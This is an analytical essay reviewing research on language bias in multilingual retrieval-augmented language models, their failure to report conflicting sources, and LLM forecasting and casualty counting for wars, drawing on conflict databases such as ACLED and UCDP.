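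English can also displace the user's language. Park and Lee (2025), in *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems*, measured this by translating documents and checking how far they rose in the search ranking:

preference = 100 × places gained / most places it could have gained

The score is the percentage of possible places a document gains in the ranking, so a document that moves from fifth place to second gains three of four places and scores 75. For English questions, translating documents into English scored about 56 and translating them into Korean about 33. For Portuguese questions, translating documents into English also scored higher, at about 47, than translating them into Portuguese, at 39.

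A year later, the same group concluded that much of this apparent preference for English came from the test questions. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion*, found that 73% of the passages containing the answers were in English Wikipedia, while each of the six other languages they list had less than 1.5%. Search software that found the right passages would therefore look biased toward English. After they corrected for this and similar factors, Portuguese scored 46 for Portuguese questions and English scored 41. They write that the preference for English "largely disappears", which slightly overstates the result, since English still led by one to three points for French, Italian and Spanish questions. The most consistent remaining preference is for the language of the question.

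For questions about foreign wars, a bias toward the language of the question is arguably worse than a general bias toward English. The best evidence about a shelled town may be in Ukrainian or Arabic, but someone who asks in English will mostly get English pages. The strength of this bias varies a lot between languages. In the Wikipedia experiment, questions in Armenian and Lao retrieved only passages in the same language, while questions in Nepali and Haitian Creole retrieved mostly passages in other languages.

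A common workaround is to translate the question into English before searching. In Park and colleagues' tests, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on Korean questions from 36% to 48%. It works well for trivia because English Wikipedia usually has the answer. For a local event in a foreign war, it could easily make the search miss the only good source. Even in their general test set, the answer passages for a quarter of the questions tied to Russian-speaking places were in Russian Wikipedia.

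A developer could instead translate the question into the language of each party to the war, search in each language separately, and reserve a few of the ten places for results from each search. This would balance the languages but wouldn't make the sources independent, and nobody has tested it on wars.

Balanced results also have a drawback, because models make better use of passages in the language of the question. *MLAIRE* (2026) reports that when the question isn't in English, replacing an English passage with an equivalent one in the user's language consistently makes the answers more accurate. Park and Lee found the same thing when they translated all the retrieved passages into one language. On Korean questions, the model Aya Expanse scored 49.7% with Korean passages and 38.1% with English ones. Their scoring exaggerates the difference, though. It counts how many three-character sequences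 from the correct answer appear in the model's answer, so a correct answer in English to a Korean question gets almost no credit.

Translating everything into the user's language before the model reads it would fix much of this. Park and Lee also have a model rewrite the translated passages using its own knowledge, which raised the Korean score to 55%. That is a sensible way to fill gaps when answering trivia questions, but for questions about a war it would mix what the source reported with what the model learned in training, including any propaganda. A reader who checked the answer against the passages couldn't tell the two apart.

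### Models that report one side and don't mention the other

Even when a search returns both sides' accounts of an attack, models often fail to report where the accounts disagree. Finding those disagreements is the main benefit of reading both.

Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, hid two contradictory sentences in a collection of real news articles. In one example, the English sentence names John Delcroft as the original singer of an invented band, and the Chinese sentence names John Ashwren. They asked 12 models for the singer's name, then swapped the languages of the two sentences and asked again. A model that picked Ashwren the first time and Delcroft the second was following the Chinese text.

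Given about 1,000 words of news, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, gave only one of the two names in all 2,400 trials. Given about 25,000 words, it gave both names in only 13 of 2,400. The other models did about as badly or found neither name. They tended to follow the language of the question and to ignore Russian. GPT-5-mini chose an English sentence over one in another language 221 times, but chose a Russian one only 38 times.

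The sentences behind that last result were about singers, newspaper editors and company bosses, so the models weren't rejecting propaganda. They would be as likely to ignore independent Russian reporting as Russian propaganda.

The instructions discouraged the models from reporting contradictions by telling them to answer with only the full name. When the researchers removed that sentence, the models reported more of the contradictions but still missed a large majority. The models were also run at the lowest reasoning setting. Östling and Kurfalı cite an earlier study in which the best models found about 60% of planted contradictions when told to look for them, so part of the problem seems to be that models don't look unless asked.

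For a question about casualties, this could cancel the benefit of retrieving sources in several languages together, because if the model reports only one side's number, the user can't tell from the answer that the other side's number exists.

Models can also draw conflicting conclusions from the same document. In the Wikipedia experiment, the search found a neutral English passage listing how six governments each classify the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. When asked in Vietnamese, the model cited this passage among others and chose Vietnam, calling its claims "well-established". When asked in Chinese, it also cited the passage but chose China. The multiple-choice format contributed to this because the models couldn't answer that several countries occupy different islands.

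### Making the model argue it out

If models overlook conflicts because nobody asks about them, one remedy is to make them compare the documents before answering. Ranaldi, Ranaldi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations*, wrote a prompt that takes the model through four steps:

1. Pick out the points in the retrieved documents that bear on the question.
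2. Go through the documents one by one, quote what each claims, and say whether it is relevant.
3. Weigh the claims against each other in a single argument from a neutral perspective.
4. Give a short answer in the language of the question.

On three sets of general knowledge questions in several languages, GPT-4o averaged 42.8% without retrieval, 57.4% with ordinary retrieval and 64.8% with the four steps. Leaving out the second or third step lowered the score most, by an average of five to seven points. Small models couldn't follow the procedure. Llama 3 8B scored slightly worse with the four steps than with ordinary retrieval until the researchers trained it on worked examples from GPT-4o.

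They also tried the method on 20 BorderLines territories, asking about each one in English and in both claimants' languages, for 60 questions in all. The score is how often GPT-4o named the country that controls the territory.

| Method | English questions | All three languages |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 75% | 66.6% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 85% | 81.6% |
| Four-step argument | 100% | 100% |

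A perfect score on 20 territories is limited evidence of accuracy, because a method that is right 90% of the time would get all 20 right about 12% of the time. The documents again came from Wikipedia, and the answer key again records only who controls each territory.

The method changed GPT-4o's Chinese answer about the Sixty-Four Villages East of the River, a district on the Amur that Russian troops took over in 1900, driving out the Chinese inhabitants. With ordinary retrieval, the model answered that Russia controls the area but that the land should historically and legally belong to the Republic of China, and it chose the Republic of China. With the four steps, it chose Russia in all three languages. The original Chinese answer already had the facts right, but the procedure changed how the model interpreted "a territory of", from who ought to have the land to who has it. This makes the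 answers consistent, but the argument in step three, which sets out both countries' cases, is probably more useful to a reader than the one-word answer.

The prompt also tells the model to reason in English, whatever the language of the question. On general knowledge questions, GPT-4o scored 6.3 points lower when it reasoned in Chinese and 8.6 points lower in Arabic, so English is the practical choice. But if the English text a model learned from favors one side, reasoning in English could give every user the same slant.

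Ranaldi and colleagues also tested the method with two irrelevant documents mixed in, and it lost less accuracy than ordinary retrieval did. They didn't test it with deliberately false documents. Neutral weighing works well when the documents are accurate but incomplete, as Wikipedia passages usually are. If one government's outlets invent a story and the other's deny it, a model that weighs both accounts neutrally may give an answer halfway between the truth and the invention. Running the four-step prompt on the pooled state media articles, where factual agreement was lowest, would show whether reasoning through the disagreements between sources can make up for their poor quality.

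## Does wider reading make predictions and event counts more accurate?

The territory experiments graded models against a list of who controls each territory, which is a poor substitute for the truth about a war. Forecasts can be graded more reliably because we eventually learn whether the event happened.

Over a set of N forecasts, the Brier score is the average of the squared errors:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

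Suppose an offensive begins and a ceasefire fails. Two forecasters put these probabilities on the offensive beginning and the ceasefire holding:

- 90% and 30%: (0.1² + 0.3²) / 2 = 0.05
- 60% and 40%: (0.4² + 0.4²) / 2 = 0.16

Both leaned the right way each time, but the first gets a better (lower) score because it was more confident. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) points out that answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. Beating that score is too easy when the event is rare. If fighting escalates in one month out of five, a forecaster who says 20% every month scores 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16 without knowing anything else about the war. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which tests models on 3,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket, therefore compares their scores with the base rate.

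### Twenty-two countries and two blanket answers

If a model has less information about wars that get little press, its forecasts about them should be less accurate. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) calculated how many English-language news articles there were about each of 22 countries per violent event or protest there. Myanmar had 0.29 articles per event and Israel had 63.9. Nemkova then gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 a country and a 30-day period and asked whether deaths would rise more than 30% above their recent level.

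The answers were yes or no, so the Brier score doesn't apply. Nemkova used F1, which combines precision (the share of warnings that came true) with recall (the share of escalations the model warned about):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect forecaster scores 1. The table includes a rule that always answers yes and a simple statistical model that is given data on recent violence but not the country's name.

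| English coverage | Escalations / cases | Llama 3.3 | GPT-4o | Always yes | Statistical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (up to 2 articles per event) | 53 / 210 | 0.403 | 0.323 | 0.403 | 0.400 |
| Medium (2 to 10) | 74 / 330 | 0.386 | 0.356 | 0.366 | 0.408 |
| High (over 10) | 5 / 120 | 0.100 | 0.000 | 0.080 | 0.370 |

Llama matched the always-yes rule in the low-coverage countries because it predicted escalation in all 210 cases. GPT-4o never predicted escalation in the four high-coverage countries, so it missed all five escalations that occurred there. Because each model gave the same answer for every case in these groups, its results there don't show forecasting ability.

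Escalations were rarer in the last group, which includes Poland and Belarus, so the always-yes rule's score also drops, from 0.403 to 0.080. The table therefore doesn't show that models do worse where there is more news.

The blanket answers don't closely follow the amount of coverage or the local language either. Llama also predicted escalation every time for Ukraine and for Israel, the most heavily covered country. It did the same for Yemen but predicted none of Lebanon's eight escalations, although both countries are Arabic-speaking. The models seem to have been judging whether a country is known for war. Nemkova measured only English coverage, so a war with rich reporting in French or Arabic could count as neglected, and the study can't show whether that reporting would have helped.

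In a second test, the models also saw how many violent events had occurred in each of three earlier months. GPT-4o's overall F1 fell from 0.333 to 0.168 and Llama's from 0.374 to 0.252. Nemkova concludes that the models interpret evidence poorly rather than lack it. That goes too far, because the statistical model had death counts and more recent data that the language models never received. Both language models also date from 2024. The result does show that adding accurate information to a prompt can make a forecast worse.

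### When news helps and when it misleads

News articles can have the same effect. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) asked four models 150 questions from prediction markets, first with no news and then with up to ten news snippets published before the question opened. Each field had 25 questions, so the four models gave 100 answers per field, and each percentage point below is one answer.

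| Field | Correct without news | Correct with news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

On geopolitics questions, the models gave five fewer correct answers with news than without it. GPT-4.1 accounted for three of the five, and GPT-5 did equally well with and without news. The drop is too small to show that news hurts forecasts about foreign affairs, but there is no sign that it helped.

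Accuracy is a safer measure here than the paper's Brier scores, some of which can't be right. GPT-4.1 got 22 of the 25 geopolitics questions right without news, yet its Brier score is 0.40. The worst possible score with 22 right answers is (22 × 0.25 + 3 × 1) / 25 = 0.34, which would mean the model barely favored the right answer 22 times and was certain of the wrong one three times. The model probably sometimes gave its confidence in "no", which the scoring treated as the probability of "yes".

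Reading the news led models to abandon some correct forecasts. One model correctly predicted that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June, then changed its answer after reading headlines that called such a rise likely. Another gave up a correct forecast about the stock market after reading a few days of excited coverage. Karkar and Chopra call these errors rumor overweighting and recency bias. Both are obvious dangers in a war, where a report of an imminent ceasefire can appear in ten languages within an hour even though it comes from one anonymous official.

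Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, saw something similar in the US and Israeli war with Iran. They asked five models 42 questions at 11 points between February 27 and March 6, 2026, giving them only news published before each point. Just before the first strikes, news reports described "significant progress" in the Geneva talks. GPT-5.4 and Gemini took these reports as a sign that Washington might prefer diplomacy, while Claude gave more weight to the size of the military buildup. Gemini also rated British involvement as fairly likely, partly because opposition politicians were loudly demanding it.

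The models scored 0.79 on average for economic questions, such as whether gas prices would rise, and 0.67 for questions about political signals and leadership. Each score is 1 minus the average gap between forecast and outcome, so higher is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.50. Unlike the Brier score, this measure rewards overstating confidence. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect to score 0.58 by answering 70% and 0.70 by answering 100%. The expected Brier scores for those answers are 0.21 and 0.30, and because lower is better, the honest answer scores better.

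Every prompt contained news, so the study can't show whether news helped. The average score fell from 0.71 at the first point to 0.61 at the last as the pool grew from 158 articles to 1,787. But the questions changed too. The pool was also less varied than its size suggests. The outlets the paper names all publish in English, and none is Iranian or Israeli.

### The missing test and its nearest substitute

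Nobody seems to have published the most direct test, which would ask one model the same questions about a war using English news, then local-language news, then both. Most research in the field uses English. The forecasting benchmark *FOReCAst* (2025) has only English questions because its source, the forecasting site Metaculus, uses English. *Forecasting Cybersecurity Incidents Using Geopolitical Data and Large Language Models* (2026) discards the non-English articles from a multilingual news archive, on the grounds that models handle English best. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) compares conflict forecasts with and without retrieved news, for regions that include the Horn of Africa and the Middle East. Splitting that news by language would turn this comparison into the direct test.

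The closest available evidence is about share prices rather than conflicts. In *When LLMs Go Abroad*, Cao, Wang and Yi (2026) asked GPT-4.1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to predict the share prices of 4,978 Chinese companies six months ahead. GPT-4.1's forecasts were on average 2.4 yuan higher than DeepSeek's, and its errors were about 12% larger. Over two years, the average company had appeared in 27 articles in the Chinese financial press and fewer than two from American sources.

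Cao and colleagues then changed one thing at a time for both models:

| Change | GPT-4.1's average forecast minus DeepSeek's |
|---|---|
| None | +2.4 yuan |
| Question in Mandarin | +1.5 yuan |
| Web search switched on | +0.5 yuan |
| Summaries of Chinese news about the company | −0.8 yuan (statistically no different from zero) |

The source language mattered more than the query language. Asking in Mandarin removed about a third of the gap, while supplying summaries of Chinese news removed all of it. DeepSeek's forecasts barely changed when it received the same summaries, presumably because it had already learned much of what they contained. Web search narrowed the gap less than the summaries did, so selecting articles about the right company also mattered.

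The missing news shifted GPT-4.1's forecasts in both directions. GPT-4.1 was more optimistic than DeepSeek when only Chinese outlets had the bad news, and slightly more pessimistic when only they had the good news. So someone who can't read the missing sources can't correct for them by adjusting every forecast in the same direction.

The experiment measured how far apart the models were, not how accurate they were. The published averages suggest that accuracy improved. They imply that GPT-4.1's average forecast was about 2.7 yuan above the average actual price before it was given the Chinese news and about 0.5 yuan below it afterward. But forecasts can be right on average and still be wrong for most companies.

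Applying this to war requires more caution. The Chinese financial press printed more bad news than good about these companies, so it supplied the bad news that American coverage lacked. A censored press at war prints more good news than bad when its own army is losing.

### Counting attacks from the news

Scoring forecasts about a war also requires reliable records. Nemkova took the outcomes from ACLED (Armed Conflict Location and Event Data), which draws largely on news and local organizations. If ACLED's researchers miss a massacre that only a Burmese-language outlet reported, a correct prediction of escalation could count as wrong. The same problem affects UCDP, the database used in the test of ChatGPT's airstrike death tolls.

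ACLED uses sources in dozens of languages, and its researchers argue that a full count of violence requires local, multilingual reporting. They say that prioritizing reliability leaves other databases dependent on international and English-language sources. In *Measurement issues in conflict event data* (2025), Öberg and Yilmaz dispute the ACLED researchers' account of why the databases differ. Öberg directs UCDP, another conflict database, so both sides are defending their own work. Comparing raw totals can't resolve the dispute, because UCDP records only events in which someone died, while ACLED also includes protests and attacks without deaths. ACLED would therefore have more events even if both used the same newspapers.

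A better way to measure what a language adds is to compare lists of the same kind of event. Suppose English sources report 60 deadly attacks in Belland and Bellandic sources report 90, with 45 on both lists. Reading both gives 60 + 90 − 45 = 105 attacks, or 75% more than English alone. The overlap can also be used to estimate how many attacks neither list includes. English sources reported 45 of the 90 attacks on the Bellandic list, or half. If they also reported half of all attacks, the true total is 60 / 0.5 = 120, and 15 attacks are on neither list.

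This method, called capture-recapture, assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make an attack more likely to appear on the other. In practice, big attacks near cities get onto both lists, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Peru's truth commission used a more elaborate version in 2003. It had records of about 24,000 people killed or missing in the country's internal conflict. Three-quarters of the reported victims had spoken Quechua or another indigenous language. The commission estimated a total of about 69,000, but the economist Silvio Rendón later put it at about 48,000, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of statistical model.

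Some attacks go unreported in every language. In Good Authority, the political scientist Nils Weidmann describes matching UCDP's events in Afghanistan for 2008 and 2009, which came from international media, with the US-led coalition's military records. According to *On the Accuracy of Media-based Conflict Event Data*, news reports were less accurate about events with few observers. In *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, Weidmann (2016) also found that differences in reporting could at least partly explain why places with cellphone coverage seemed to have more violence, since witnesses there could call a journalist. Other researchers checked data from 2007 to 2009 and found no sign of this bias, so it may depend on the war. Where it exists, translation won't help with the unreported attacks, because there are no articles about them to translate.

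Editors also decide which events to ignore, and Baum and Zhukov's study of Libya shows how large this effect can be. The table gives the share of newspapers that ran any story about Libya on days after each type of event.

| Event | In democracies | In non-democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent protest | 22% | 8% |
| Government killing of civilians | 22% | 11% |
| Rebel killing of civilians | 16% | 18% |

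The difference in the last row could be due to chance, but the others are large. Newspapers in democracies supplied 86% of the articles, so a model trained on all of them would mostly reflect those newspapers' priorities.

Baum and Zhukov compiled a separate list of 1,510 events to establish what had happened on each day. They drew on several dozen outlets, including Al Jazeera, the BBC, Reuters, and the Russian and Chinese state agencies RIA Novosti and Xinhua. They chose agencies from different regions so that one agency's omissions wouldn't leave events off the list. This is a sensible use of state media because each event is listed once, however many articles mention it, so an agency can't gain influence by publishing more.

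Reading more sources turns up more real attacks but can also turn up reports of attacks that never happened, so a longer list is more accurate only if someone checks the entries.

### Low, best and high

Under UCDP's rules, coders try to trace each report to its original source, so several newspapers quoting one ministry count as one claim. They record low, best and high estimates of deaths, and list dead civilians separately from dead fighters. If they can't tell which of two figures is more reliable, they generally use the lower one as the best estimate. ACLED publishes a single figure and also prefers conservative estimates.

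Suppose a shell hits a village in Belland. Six Arlandic newspapers quote their defense ministry as saying that it killed 40 fighters. The mayor says 25 civilians died, and a hospital doctor reports 14 bodies. A coder following these rules would treat these eight reports as three claims. If the coder doesn't find the ministry's figure credible and has no reason to trust the mayor over the doctor, they would record death estimates of 14 (low), 14 (best) and 25 (high).

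Preferring lower figures keeps wartime boasting from inflating the count, but it can also make the count too low. If the mayor was right, the best estimate is 44% too low and will stay that way until better evidence appears. An army that wants to hide civilian deaths can also exploit the rule by issuing its own low figure, unless the coders recognize it as unreliable. Under the theory of opposed sources, readers likewise have to know what each side wants them to believe.

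An AI system could probably do much of this work, since it can extract a figure, a date and a place from articles in many languages and note whom each article quotes. Tracing claims to their origin would also counter models' tendency to accept whichever claim appears most often in what they read. But the instructions would have to require a range, because models that find two conflicting answers usually report only one. Requiring a dated article for every death toll would have caught many of GPT-3.5's mistakes about airstrikes, in which it gave one attack the toll of another.

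Matching reports across languages is hard. Russian outlets use the name Artyomovsk for the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut, so a system that treats the names as two cities would count one strike there as two. Deciding which source to believe is harder still, because models tend to give more weight to official sources than to private individuals, which in the example means favoring the ministry's account over the doctor's.

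Researchers could test this by choosing attacks that happened after a model's training ended, giving the model the articles that UCDP's coders used, and comparing its three estimates with the coders'. They could then remove the articles in one language at a time to see how much each language contributes to the count. For attacks whose victims investigators later listed by name, this would also show whether the extra sources brought the estimate closer to the true death toll.
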